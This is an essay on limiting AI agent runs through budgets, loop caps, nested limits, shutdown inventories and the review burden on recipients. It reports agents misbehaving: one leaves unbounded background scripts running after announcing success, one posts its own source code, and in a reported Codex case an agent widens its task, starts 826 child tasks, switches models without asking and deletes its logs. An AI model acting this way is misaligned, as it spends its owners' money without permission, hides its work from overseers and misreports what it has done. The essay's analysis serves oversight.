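*StopLoss* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) instead trained small, separate models on finished coding runs to estimate from an agent's last three actions and results whether the run would fail. On 425 runs by GPT-5.6 Luna, the system stopped 5 per cent of the failing runs and 1 per cent of the successful ones, and the cost per success fell by 4.5 per cent. With the much larger GPT-5.6 Sol making the estimates, it stopped 20.2 per cent of the failing runs but also 8.2 per cent of the successful ones. The checks cost $33.20 instead of 44 cents, and the cost per success more than doubled.

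On a more expensive set of tasks, the small models lowered the cost per success by 24 per cent, but they also stopped 28 per cent of the runs that would have succeeded. An operator who looked only at cost per success would miss that loss. *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lets the operator choose beforehand what share of the runs that would succeed must be allowed to finish, such as 90 per cent. Its method uses the model's internal activity, which customers of closed models usually can't see.

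### Alerts and halts

An alert notifies someone of a problem while the work continues, whereas a halt stops the work whether or not anyone is watching. Many systems use both. *HiveMind* (2026) warns an agent when it has used 85 per cent of its tokens, then saves its state and stops it at 100 per cent. *SPOQ* (2026) recommends a warning at 80 per cent, slower work at 90 and a halt at 100.

If a person gets a warning when an agent has used $80 of a $100 cap, the agent has $20 left. The accounting agent would have spent that in less than two seconds. An agent that spends $20 an hour would take an hour, so the person could still have time to respond even if they didn't read the warning immediately.

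Warnings can also go to the model. In *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?*, agents without a running count of their commands tended to use their whole allowance exploring and submit nothing, so the researchers added a count. But a model that is told its limit may still misjudge what it can finish. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replayed recorded runs to five models and asked at each step how much more they would need, or whether the task was impossible. On runs that eventually failed, after 60 per cent of the budget had been used, the models still called the task feasible more than 70 per cent of the time, and they mostly recognised failure only in the last fifth.

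Even so, a program can reasonably stop a run when the model reports that the task is impossible, without letting a run continue just because the model reports that it is nearly done. When Lin and colleagues stopped runs in which the model had reported that the task was impossible, they saved 28 to 64 per cent of the tokens on failed runs, and the success rate fell by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

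A detector can warn the agent before halting the run. The detector in *Same Model, Different Harness* sends the model a message saying that the same attempt has produced the same failure and that it should try something else. This is a sensible first response, but the number of warnings also needs a cap, or an agent that ignores them will keep getting them.

### Covering the path that repeats

Some agent programs lack even a basic cap on their loops. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, built a scanner that searches source code for loops that could call models or tools without limit. They ran it on 6,549 public Python projects that use at least one of eight common agent frameworks. The scanner raised 74 alerts, and the researchers read the code and confirmed 68 unbounded loops in 47 projects. The most common patterns were retries after an error or a rejected result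 (17 loops), repeated tool calls (16) and conversations between agents with no limit on turns (14).

Their central point is that a limit has to cover the path that repeats. One of their examples comes from a project called bisheng. Part of its code calls a model and, if the reply contains a web search request, adds the request to the record and calls the model again. This outer loop continues as long as the model's replies contain tool requests. An inner loop goes through the requests in each reply and exits if it reaches one for anything other than a web search. But exiting the inner loop doesn't end the outer one, so the program calls the model again.

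The outer loop in this code ends only when the model stops calling tools. This is like telling a clerk to try each supplier at most three times without limiting how often the clerk may go through the list. Someone skimming the code would see an exit and might think the loop was safe. To bound the outer loop, a programmer would have to count the passes and stop after, say, ten.

The six false alarms were loops with effective limits set somewhere the scanner couldn't link to the loop. One relied on a framework's default of three iterations. A person could easily overlook such a default too, and lose the limit by switching frameworks.

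The scan does not estimate how common runaway work is. It deliberately leaves out agents that keep acting without making progress unless their code lacks a limit. A program with a cap of 10,000 steps would pass, although an agent could waste nearly all of them. Many of the 68 loops may also end properly almost every time, because the model usually stops calling tools. The scanner missed at least seven other unbounded loops, which the researchers found when they checked alerts from two other methods.

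### How nested limits multiply

Suppose an agent gives a job to 5 helpers. Each helper may try 10 times, and each try may take 20 turns. These look like modest limits, but together they allow

5 × 10 × 20 = 1,000 model calls

If the setting means 10 retries after a first try, the total is 1,100. If the software that contacts the provider also makes up to three attempts at each call, the provider could receive more than 3,000 requests.

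Now suppose a reviewing program sends the combined result back until it passes, and nobody has capped the number of reviews. Each review can set off another 1,000 calls, so the total number of calls no longer has a limit, even though every loop except the outermost has one.

Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, give a formula for work that passes through several stages, where a later stage can send it back to an earlier one. If the stages are allowed m attempts in total, and the work can go back at most R times, the largest possible number of attempts is

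(R + 1) × m

Three stages with four attempts each and two returns give a total of 3 × 12 = 36 attempts. The formula works only if R, the number of returns, is a single count for the whole job. Each return gives the stages a fresh set of attempts, so if every stage has its own allowance of returns, two stages can keep sending work back to each other for ever.

The safest setup also has one limit that covers the whole run. In *Async-RBench* (2026), the main agent may give 100 responses and each helper 40, but all of them share a cut-off of five million tokens. A forgotten retry setting can then use up those tokens early, but it can't raise the total.

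### Choosing a cap

Suppose an operator has records of many similar runs. The agent can solve 80 per cent of the tasks. It reaches 90 per cent of these successes by turn 30 and 99 per cent by turn 80. When it can't solve a task, it keeps going.

Out of 1,000 runs, 800 will eventually succeed. By turn 30, 720 of them have done so and 280 runs are unfinished, of which 80 will still succeed. An unfinished run therefore has a 29 per cent chance at that point. By turn 80, 792 have succeeded, and only 8 of the remaining 208 ever will, which is about 4 per cent. In general, if s is the share of tasks the agent can solve and F is the share of successes that have already arrived, the chance that an unfinished run will succeed is

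s(1 − F)/(1 − sF)

The operator needs to know what the extra turns cost to decide whether that chance is worth paying for. Suppose each turn costs 10 cents, the successes in each period occur halfway through it on average, and the last eight successes occur by turn 200.

| Turns | Runs unfinished at the start | Successes in the period | Turns used by all runs | Cost per success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
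| 1–30 | 1,000 | 720 | 19,200 | $2.67 |
| 31–80 | 280 | 72 | 12,200 | $16.94 |
| 81–200 | 208 | 8 | 24,480 | $306 |

If a solved task is worth $10, the agent should stop at turn 30. If it is worth $50, the agent should continue to turn 80, and if it is worth $1,000, even a 4 per cent chance of success justifies continuing to turn 200. External costs can lower these limits. If every turn also takes up 50 cents' worth of somebody's time, successes between turns 31 and 80 cost about $102 each, so the agent should stop working on the $50 task at turn 30.

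Reliable figures for setting a cap are hard to get because an existing cap cuts off runs that would have succeeded later. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, Smékal (2026) first ran coding tasks with a limit of 60 turns, which cut off 112 runs. When Smékal reran them with a limit of 120, 108 succeeded. These tasks were nearly always solvable, so an unfinished run was usually just slow. In *SWE-CI* (2026), by contrast, weaker models tended to use all 20 of their turns without meeting the remaining requirements, while stronger ones finished early. Operators should occasionally let a few randomly chosen runs go well past the cap to find out whether unfinished runs are slow or stuck.

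A cap for one model may not suit another. Gao and Peng (2025), in *More with Less*, ran three models on 100 coding tasks without a limit. About three quarters of Gemini 2.5 Pro's runs ended within 45 turns, but only about a quarter of Claude 4 Sonnet's did. Gao and Peng then capped each model at the turn count by which three quarters of its unlimited runs had ended. Costs fell by 24 to 68 per cent, with little effect on the number of tasks solved. The agents also received reminders of how many turns they had left, so some of the saving may have come from those. With a much tighter cap, Gemini's success rate fell sharply. All three models are now old, so the method of setting caps is more useful than the specific figures.

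Extra turns often improve results only slightly. When *PANINI-DR* (2026) raised the limit for research agents from 20 turns to 80, accuracy on 150 questions rose from 73.3 to 76.0 per cent, and the agents used 2.8 times as many input tokens. The longer runs gained 14 correct answers and lost 10, a net gain of four, so much of the difference could be chance.

To set a spending cap, an operator can start with one cheap trial run. Smékal used an 11-cent run to predict what the same task would cost with other instructions and effort settings. The typical error was 36 per cent, compared with 161 per cent without any measurement. Multiplying the prediction by 1.9 covered the true average cost in 90 per cent of cases. A prediction of $1 would therefore suggest a cap of about $2, or somewhat more because individual runs vary around the average. The study covers only one model and five tasks.

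### Stopping without leaving a mess

If the program kills the agent as soon as it reaches a limit, the operator may lose useful work and have a half-finished change to deal with. Suppose an agent is updating the names and bank details of 300 suppliers. If it stops partway through supplier 140, that supplier may have a new name and old bank details. The program should stop the agent between complete changes, or the agent should work on a copy that replaces the original only when the copy is ready.

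Actions that affect the outside world need more care. If the limit takes effect just after the agent has sent a payment request, the program may have no record of whether the payment went through. *Agent libOS* counts the full reserved amount as used when the outcome is unclear, and points out that an accounting failure can't undo an action that has already happened. Whoever resumes the work should look up the payment before trying again. The program should also shut down any servers the agent has rented.

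An agent needs part of its budget to save its work. Bhardwaj and colleagues set aside a reserve so that an agent that reaches its limit still leaves a handover note. With a $5 cap and a 25-cent reserve, ordinary work stops at $4.75, and the reserve pays for a note on what is done, what is missing and what the agent has already tried. Because agents tend to overestimate their progress, the program that runs the agent should add the facts from its own log to the note.

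A stopped run should also count as a failure unless the result passes its check. Macedo lists five endings: success, nothing to do, blocked, stalled and exhausted, and never counts an error or an empty budget as success. *Async-RBench* also records why a run ended separately from its score. This is sensible because an agent may reach its cap just after finishing good work, or stop voluntarily after doing bad work.

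Finally, restarting an agent that has reached its cap should require a new decision. If a scheduler restarts the agent and resets its count every time it reaches the cap, the scheduler is an uncapped outer loop. Jenkins's self-refilling wallet worked the same way. Before adding more money, someone should check why the run stopped and what will be different next time. If nothing will be different, the chance of success is still the one calculated at the cap.

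### Long jobs and staged budgets

Caps can cut off valuable work, since hard tasks take the longest and may be worth the most. In the example, a cap at turn 30 loses 80 of the 800 successes. But raising the cap to turn 80 for every run would use 12,200 more turns, and 10,000 of those would go to runs that will never succeed.

A staged budget gives each run a small allowance and adds more if there is evidence of progress. Suppose the program checks at turn 30 whether the agent passes more tests than it did at turn 20, and this check lets seven eighths of the runs that would eventually succeed continue, along with a quarter of those that wouldn't. Then 120 runs continue instead of 280, and they produce 63 successes by turn 80 instead of 72. They use 4,425 turns, so each success costs about $7 instead of $17.

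The check still loses nine successes. It saves 7,775 turns, or about $86 for each success lost, so it is worth using if a solved task is worth less than $86. If a solved task is worth more, it is better to let all 280 runs continue to turn 80.

Gao and Peng tested a simpler version that gave an agent one extension if it hadn't finished within a low limit, whether or not it had made progress. This reduced costs by a further 12 to 24 per cent compared with giving every run the higher limit from the start, and the agents solved about as many tasks or more.

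The next stage can also use a different model. Zhou, Sviridov and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades*, used recorded runs to simulate giving each task to a small model first. If the small model ran out of time or its work failed the tests, a larger model started the task from scratch. This cut computing costs by 16.4 per cent without solving fewer tasks. Very short time limits stopped the small model on tasks it would have solved, and the largest saving came with the longest limit tested, two hours. The average task took 84.5 minutes instead of 41.6, so the method suits work that nobody is waiting for. The method also relied on the benchmark's tests to recognise failure, and few operators have tests that good.

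*Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) keeps the edits from a stopped run for the next attempt, because a failing run may still contain useful work.

The evidence for releasing more budget should come from something other than the agent's own account, such as tests passed or phone numbers confirmed. Such evidence is hard to get when work shows no progress for a long time. An agent tracing a fault may rule out four possible causes before it finds the real one, and the number of passing tests won't change until then. The program could count the causes that a test has ruled out, or a person could read the handover note and decide whether to release more. Either way, the number of extensions also needs a cap.

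## Stopping groups of agents and background processes

A cap on an agent's steps or spending covers only what that agent does itself, so work can continue indefinitely even if every agent obeys its cap. Suppose the agent that looks up supplier numbers may take 120 steps and uses three of them to start helpers. Each helper also gets 120 steps and can start more helpers. The agent could also send a message that another agent answers, or set up a program that runs every hour, then report success and stop.

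Running several agents at once is already fairly common. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that more than 10 per cent of users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, manage three or more agents at once at some point each week.

A cap on how many agents run at the same time doesn't limit the total number that run. The command-line version of Codex can run six helper agents at once, according to *GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna* (Vaughan, 2026). If each helper takes ten minutes and another then replaces it, 864 helpers can run in a day.

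### Four attempts to create a loop

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, gave AI agents their own virtual machines, email accounts and access to the chat service Discord, and left them running day and night. For two weeks, twenty researchers tried to make them fail. In one set of tests, a person tried four times to draw two agents owned by other people, Ash and Flux, into an endless loop.

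The tester began by asking Ash to look for recently changed files and keep checking until nothing had changed. Ash found one changed file, kept checking at increasing intervals for about three minutes, reported that the files were stable, and stopped. The request contained an end condition, and Ash applied it sensibly.

Next, the tester asked Ash to write the time of its latest check into a file and to watch that same file for signs that it was out of date, so that each check would change the file. Ash started two background scripts, one to update the file and one to monitor it, and announced "Setup Complete!" Neither script had a stopping condition. When the tester asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash correctly answered that they would waste resources and be hard to shut down later. It then left both scripts running and offered to build a version that could handle more files.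 A step cap or no-progress detector on Ash would not have triggered, because Ash's own run was short and ended in apparent success.

In the third attempt, Ash contacted Flux on Discord to discuss recent projects. Flux mistook its own earlier messages for those of a second copy of itself and began posting its source code publicly to compare it with the supposed copy's. Ash described the mistake accurately but did nothing about it. After about six minutes, Flux cleared up the confusion and ended the conversation.

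Finally, the tester told both agents to act as relays. Whenever one posted a message, the other had to respond with its thoughts and a follow-up question. The exchange lasted at least nine days and had used about 60,000 tokens when the researchers wrote it up. It started with a question about how agents coordinate, and the agents then designed their own coordination procedure. Flux also scheduled a job to check indefinitely for new messages from Ash.

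The relay is weak evidence that agents fall into loops by themselves, because the instruction required them to keep replying. Four attempts are also too few to show how often loops occur. The paper says all four used a disproportionate amount of resources, which seems inconsistent with Ash's three-minute check. Elsewhere in the study, the agents rarely scheduled work for themselves and usually asked people for detailed instructions. The two scripts are more worrying, because Ash turned a short request into permanent processes and then reported success.

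Shapira and colleagues ran these tests because of an earlier incident. Two agents seemed to be stuck replying to each other, and an owner panicked and took Flux down. The researchers later learned that a user had been stepping in every few messages to make the agents write more, so the agents "were not really in an infinite loop". That conversation and the nine-day relay could look much the same to someone watching the channel. To tell them apart, an owner has to see what triggered each message.

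An agent may also be unable to leave a conversation. In another test, Ash announced "I'm done responding" more than a dozen times but replied whenever someone new addressed it, because it had no way to mute incoming messages. To end such an exchange reliably, the program running the agent has to stop delivering messages to it.

### Nine days for less than two dollars

The relay would hardly have cost enough to alert anyone. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* lists OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at $5 per million tokens read and $30 per million written. Ash and Flux ran on a different model, but at these prices 60,000 tokens would cost between 30 cents and $1.80, or at most 20 cents a day. A spending alert set at $5 a day would never go off. An alert on the conversation's age or number of messages could have caught the relay on its first day.

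Scheduled work can escape notice in the same way, because each run is short and ends normally. In *Codex Chronicle generated 572 background summaries overnight and consumed quota* (2026), a user reports turning on Chronicle, a Codex feature that writes summaries in the background. On 14 May it saved 572 summaries, one a minute from midnight until nine in the morning, although the file names described them as ten-minute summaries. The user hadn't asked for any of these runs and believed they had used up the account's allowance. A limit on each run wouldn't have helped, because the program seems to have started new runs too often.

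### A report of 826 child tasks

A case from July 2026 is at the other extreme and is much harder to verify. According to Cross (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs*, a Codex user asked for a check of one product module's user interface. The agent started 826 child tasks, switched to a more expensive model without asking, and expanded the job into login systems, audits and release work. Cross reports that this cost an estimated $78,000 and that the agent deleted most of its logs.

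Cross names neither the user nor the original post, and there seems to be no first-hand account to check the story against. Cross reports that one cluster of 104 tasks recorded 147.9 billion tokens on the user's local counters. At GPT-5.6 Sol's price of 50 cents per million for cached text, which the model has already read, those tokens would cost about $74,000, close to the $78,000 estimate for all 826 tasks. At $5 per million, they would cost about $740,000. The $78,000 may therefore have been calculated from token counters rather than taken from a bill.

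The cluster in Cross's story used an average of 1.4 billion tokens per task, which is surprisingly high. *One turn of our Claude Code agent used 3.57 billion tokens*, a first-hand report from rulestack, describes a single prompt that ran for 23 hours. Its 22 long-lived helpers used 2.34 billion tokens in total, or about 106 million each. Cross's tasks would each have used 13 times as many, unless the counters included some text more than once.

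OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 goes beyond what the user intended more often than GPT-5.5 did, though still rarely. This makes the story a little more plausible but doesn't confirm any of its figures. The report by rulestack is better evidence that one prompt can lead to an enormous amount of work. That case involved only 22 helpers, which many limits would allow.

### How one task becomes many

Whether a group of tasks dies out depends mainly on how many new tasks each one starts. Call this average m, and call the expected total T. The original task counts as one. It starts m others on average, and each of those leads to an expected T tasks, counting itself. Therefore

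T = 1 + mT

which gives

T = 1/(1 − m)

as long as m is below 1. In the table, the original task is generation 0, the tasks it starts are generation 1, and so on.

| Tasks that each task starts, on average (m) | Expected total | Expected number in generation 30 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2 | almost 0 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.04 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.74 |
| 1 | no finite value | 1 |
| 1.2 | no finite value | 237 |

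Raising m, the average number of new tasks each task starts, from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the expected total number of tasks by ten, although an operator watching a few tasks would hardly notice the difference. Job sizes can also vary widely around the average. Suppose each task has a 45 per cent chance of starting two others and otherwise starts none. Then m is 0.9 and the expected total is 10, but 55 per cent of jobs consist of a single task, and the rare large jobs account for most of the work.

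When m is exactly 1, each generation is on average as large as the one before, and the expected total is infinite. A particular job may still end, because by chance all the tasks in some generation may start nothing. Above 1, the expected size of each generation grows, and there is a real chance that the job never ends. If each task has a 60 per cent chance of starting two others and otherwise starts none, m is 1.2. The chance q that the job dies out satisfies

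q = 0.4 + 0.6q²

because either the first task starts nothing or both of its children's lines must die out. The answer is two thirds, so one job in three would run for ever if nothing stopped it. An operator who tried this system three times would see all three jobs end by themselves 30 per cent of the time, and might conclude that it was safe.

The same calculation applies to messages. Under the relay instruction, every message gets exactly one reply, so m is 1 and the exchange can't end by chance. If each agent left one message in 20 unanswered, the exchange would last 20 messages on average. If three agents each answer everything the other two post, every message gets two replies, and the tenth round of replies contains 1,024 messages.

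An operator can't assume that m stays the same, either. Suppose each task starts 0.9 others on average, and each failed task also starts one repair task. If 5 per cent fail, m is 0.95 and the expected total is 20. If 10 per cent fail, m reaches 1. By making more tasks fail, a fault in a shared database could therefore cause a group that would have finished to run endlessly. Repeated contact between computers had a similar effect on the copies of the Morris worm.

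The value of m in Cross's story is unknown because the article doesn't explain which tasks started which. One agent may have started all 826 directly, or each task may have started one or two more.

### One budget for all descendants

If every task gets its own $5 budget and m is 0.9, a job costs up to $50 on average, but some jobs can cost far more. A single $50 budget shared by the whole job, including every descendant (its helpers, their helpers and so on), keeps the total from exceeding $50, whatever m is.

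Reserving the price of each call in advance matters even more for a group of agents than for a single agent. Without it, 20 agents could check a shared balance of $1 at the same moment, start a 30-cent call each and spend $6. A shared account also lets one wasteful agent use up the whole budget. A parent agent can avoid this by giving each child a fixed part of its own allowance, but then one child may run out while another has money left.

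The budget should be in money, because tasks differ so much in price. In *5.6 Custom agent profile + model selector not functioning*, a user reports that helpers assigned cheaper models all inherited the main agent's expensive one instead. The user's weekly allowance fell from 100 to 69 per cent in a couple of hours. GPT-5.6 Sol costs five times as much per token as GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest model in the series, so the bill could vary widely even with a cap of 100 tasks.

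In a separate article, Vaughan (2026) explains that most frameworks count tokens against a budget but don't enforce it, and describes a Codex setting, new in version 0.142.0, that does. Cross reports that the user in the 826-task story was running a test build of 0.144.0, so the user may have had such a limit available without setting it.

Even an enforced budget limits only the spending routed through it. *My codex session hit its subscription limit* describes a July bill of $812 when the configured limit was $600. Part of the bill came from child programs whose requests never appeared in the agent's own log. A budget also takes a long time to stop cheap work. At 20 cents a day, Ash and Flux would have needed 250 days to spend $50.

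One runaway job may go unnoticed if the only budget is for the whole team. PC Gamer's *The creator of OpenClaw used $1,300,000+ of OpenAI tokens in 30 days* describes three people who deliberately ran about 100 agents. Their usage averaged about $43,000 a day, so $78,000 of unwanted usage would have been less than two days of normal work. Each job needs its own budget, based on what that job is worth.

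### Limits on depth and number

A depth limit restricts how many generations of helpers a job can have. With a limit of two, the original agent can start helpers, and those helpers can start a second generation, which can't start any more. If each agent can start only a limited number of others, the depth limit keeps the total finite even when m is above 1. For example, if each can start ten, a depth limit of two allows 1 + 10 + 100 = 111 tasks, and a limit of three allows 1,111.

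Cross blames the 826 tasks partly on the lack of a depth limit. But if one agent started them all directly, they were all in generation 1, and any depth limit that permits helpers would have allowed them. A cap on the total number of tasks would have worked whether or not one agent started them all directly. It would be less effective against a few helpers that run for a very long time, as rulestack's did.

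A depth limit can also hinder useful work. An agent at the lowest level may find that its task consists of ten separate searches, which it then has to do one after another. It could instead ask its parent to start the extra helpers, which would keep the decision with an agent that can see more of the job.

Neither Ash nor Flux had started the other, so a limit on descendants wouldn't have applied to their conversation. The program needs a separate counter for messages. It can number each reply one higher than the message it answers, and stop delivering replies at 20. But if a scheduled job posts a new message every morning, the count would restart at zero each time, so the program also has to limit the schedule.

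### Permissions that run out

A background process can outlast every agent involved in starting it. One safeguard is to give it permission to run for a fixed period, such as a week, and have the operating system or cloud provider shut it down unless someone renews the permission. Ash's two scripts would then have stopped within a week even if everyone had forgotten them. Something outside the process has to shut it down, because a faulty script may fail to check its own expiry date.

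The formula given earlier for how often to recheck a goal also gives a sensible length for the period. Suppose a process costs $2 a day, it has a 2 per cent chance each day of becoming unnecessary, and deciding whether to renew it takes $1 worth of somebody's time. The best interval is

√(2 × 1/(0.02 × 2)) = 7.1 days

For a script that costs 2 cents a day, it is about 71 days. Asking about every small script daily would waste more than the scripts do, and people who receive 50 renewal requests a day will probably approve them all without reading them.

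Automatic renewal defeats the purpose of making permissions expire. If an agent can renew its own permission, or a scheduled job renews every permission, the processes can again run forever, while the records make it look as if someone keeps approving them. Renewal should require a person's approval, or at least evidence from outside the process that somebody still uses its results.

Expiry dates can also stop useful services. If a script that backs up a firm's accounts every night expires, the firm may not notice until it needs the backup. Like the clinic's server, such a script should have a review date rather than an expiry date. Somebody has to decide beforehand which processes get this exception, and an agent shouldn't be able to grant it to its own scripts.

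### An owner and an inventory

Every process, including one started by an agent, should have a named person who receives its renewal requests, can stop it and answers for its cost. A team makes a poor owner because each member can assume that another will deal with the request. In the relay experiment, the person who gave the instruction didn't own the agents or bear the cost, so they had little reason to end the exchange.

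An owner still has to pay attention. A Semafor journalist described an agent that reviewed the same data over and over on a computer the journalist normally reached remotely. The journalist was abroad with a poor connection and wasn't checking on the agent, which ran up a bill of just under $500. People also change jobs, and their processes keep running under their names. If the owner doesn't answer by the deadline, the permission should lapse or pass to a named deputy.

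As a last check, before a job counts as finished, the program should list everything the job started that is still running or due to run later. This includes helper agents, scripts, rented servers and scheduled jobs, which a check of running processes alone would miss. Each item then has to end or pass to a named owner with an expiry date. After Ash's "Setup Complete!" message, the list would have contained two scripts.

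The list should come from the operating system and the provider's account, since an agent may omit something or, as in Cross's story, delete its logs. Even then, the list covers only the places the program searches, so it won't include a script on another machine or a server rented through a different account. A list made for one job would also miss a feature like Chronicle, which no job started, so somebody should occasionally list everything on the machine.

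The order of the shutdown matters too. If the operator stops the helpers first, their parent may treat the stops as failures and start replacements. A safer order is to block new tasks and switch off the schedules, stop the parents, stop the helpers, and then make the list again to check whether anything has restarted.

An inventory also doesn't show which processes somebody still needs. If nobody recognises a process, pausing it for a week is usually safer than deleting it, because anyone who depends on it will probably complain. This test fails for processes like a yearly tax export, which nobody would miss until the following spring.

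## Protecting the people who receive the output

An agent can finish on time, stay within its budget and leave no scripts running, yet still create a lot of work for the people who have to read its reports, check its figures and answer its emails. AI has reduced the work of producing these things much more than the work of dealing with them, and the operator's bill doesn't include the recipients' time.

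A reviewer who can handle 10 items a day keeps up when 8 arrive each day. If 20 arrive each day instead, the backlog grows by 10 a day and reaches 300 after 30 days. If arrivals then drop back to 8, the reviewer has time for only 2 old items a day and needs another 150 days to clear the backlog.

Long waits begin before the reviewer is fully occupied, because items arrive in bunches and some take much longer than others. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, the average time from an item's arrival to the end of its review is

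1/(c − a) days

where c is the number of items the reviewer can handle per day and a is the average number that arrive. With a capacity of 10, the average is half a day at 8 arrivals, two days at 9.5 and ten days at 9.9. An operator whose agent adds fewer than two items a day could therefore make everybody wait twenty times as long.

A reviewer under this pressure can also read less carefully. The queue then stays short, so the change is harder to notice.

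### More code to review

Researchers have measured this most closely in software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They matched each developer who started using an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. Developers who used the full range of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, made 180 per cent more commits (saved sets of changes) than their matches. They worked on 50 per cent more projects but published only 30 per cent more releases (packaged versions for users).

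Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to later stages, such as review, where people still do much of the work. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort. This number measures how easily one can replace the other, and at zero neither could replace the other at all. To see what 0.25 implies, suppose a stage combines an amount of code X with an amount of human effort H, and both start at 1 with equal weight:

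output = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

The 3 comes from 1/0.25 − 1. Doubling the code raises output by 21 per cent, and an unlimited amount of code raises it by only 26 per cent. The equal weights are invented, but with any weights there is a limit to how far more code alone can raise output.

Slower growth in releases doesn't prove that anyone was harmed. Reviewers may have been right to reject code that nobody needed, and each release may contain more than before. Demirer and colleagues also found that the number of new apps rose in four marketplaces, but the total use of new apps in their first three months did not. They can't tell whether the extra apps were poor or people hadn't found them yet.

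*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examined 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at one software firm. Pull requests are proposed code changes that a colleague is normally meant to review. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer asked engineers to double their output with AI. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from an average of 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The firm's total grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the average load per reviewer doubled.

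The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. Applying these shares to every 100 pull requests in early 2025, and to the 310 that had taken their place a year later, gives roughly these numbers:

| What people did | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
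| Reviewed it without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| Didn't review it | 11 | 99 |

People commented on more pull requests than before, but the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. Automated reviewers reviewed many of these, and by the end of the period they covered about 84 per cent of pull requests.

The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change did not rise, and across the company it fell slightly. Reversals per developer rose to 1.4 times the earlier level, but pull requests per developer rose more. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. It could also mean that much of the old reviewing was unnecessary. But developers reverse a faulty change only after someone notices the fault, and reversals don't measure whether the code is becoming harder to maintain. The firm was also unusually keen on AI and set no spending limit for its coding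 tools, so its reviewers may have had more to review than those at most firms.

The evidence from public projects is less clear. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers more than 2,000 code repositories from AI developers and larger organisations. Among pull requests without traces of AI, about 80 per cent had been reviewed by someone other than their author. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those with traces of AI. This gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for it.

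Science may face a similar problem. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, forecasts a wave of AI-generated ideas. It calls validating them the biggest question for policymakers and science funders, and says peer review will need new approaches to cope. More untested ideas wouldn't clearly be a harm, since nobody has to test them all and a laboratory with more ideas can choose better ones. They become a burden when they reach other people, for example as papers to referee.

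### How curl changed its rules

In the company that He and colleagues studied, the people who wrote and reviewed the code at least had the same employer, whereas the curl project has to deal with strangers. curl is a free program and code library for transferring data over networks. Daniel Stenberg, its founder and lead developer, says it has perhaps 30 billion installations.

In 2019 curl set up a bug bounty, which paid people for reporting vulnerabilities (faults that an attacker could exploit). It paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. For years, over 15 per cent of reports were real, but in 2025 the share fell below 5 per cent. Stenberg's *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), a set of talk slides, analyses one AI-written report in which the faulty function, the crash and the evidence for it were invented. curl stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026.

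The number of reports fell at first, then rose again from about March, although reporters were no longer paid. This time most were accurate. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) writes that made-up reports have practically disappeared since the spring, so the popular story of a project overwhelmed by AI nonsense is out of date. By May, according to *The pressure* (2026), curl was receiving more than one report a day, twice the 2025 rate. It received 18 on one Thursday that month, which Stenberg's weekly email *[Daniel's week] May 18, 2026* compares to two months' worth two years earlier. Each report takes hours or days to assess, and the better ones take longer because a maintainer can't dismiss them after a quick look.

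In July the curl maintainers stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month. *What the bliss taught us* (2026) describes immediate relief and a return to neglected work. Only one report got through, by private email, and Stenberg ignored it. But the break could not reduce the number of faults in curl, and Stenberg thought reports might have piled up elsewhere. He did not yet know whether attackers had benefited.

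curl changed its rules again after receiving about ten new reports a day on several days in October. As Stenberg (2026) explains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, the project has since 26 October asked people to report low- or medium-severity vulnerabilities in public, and it handles only the more serious ones privately. Public reporting doesn't reduce the work per report, but it lets more people share that work. It also gives attackers slightly longer to exploit a fault before users get the fix, which is why the rule excludes severe faults.

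People who receive unwanted work can't always refuse it. The maintainers had discussed dismissing all low-severity reports but decided against it, because reporters can appeal under the rules of CVE, the international catalogue of vulnerabilities, and somebody else would then register the fault.

The same week, curl lowered its limit on open pull requests to two per contributor. Stenberg's weekly email *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026* attributes the lower limit to a steep rise in AI-assisted changes of mixed quality, some from people who didn't seem to understand what their agent had written. The limit applies whether or not a contributor uses AI.

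On 5 November, Anthropic's OSS-Scanner, a service that searches open-source software for vulnerabilities, sent 45 findings in one email to curl, which had volunteered for this. Stenberg (2026) reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers accepted five as vulnerabilities. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs at all, and one recommended a change that would have created the vulnerability it warned about. Although 41 findings pointed to real problems, nearly all the problems were minor, and some could arise only in situations that no user had ever met. The project had also raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability, so the low acceptance rate isn't fully comparable with earlier ones.

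The scanner sent another 25 findings in early December, all of low severity, and the maintainers put them aside until after their release on 9 December. Stenberg's weekly email *[Daniel's week] December 5, 2026* also reports 19 confirmed vulnerabilities awaiting publication. But it reports a record number of new contributors too, many of whom seem to have got the help and confidence they needed from AI. They fix bugs, although somebody has to review their work as well.

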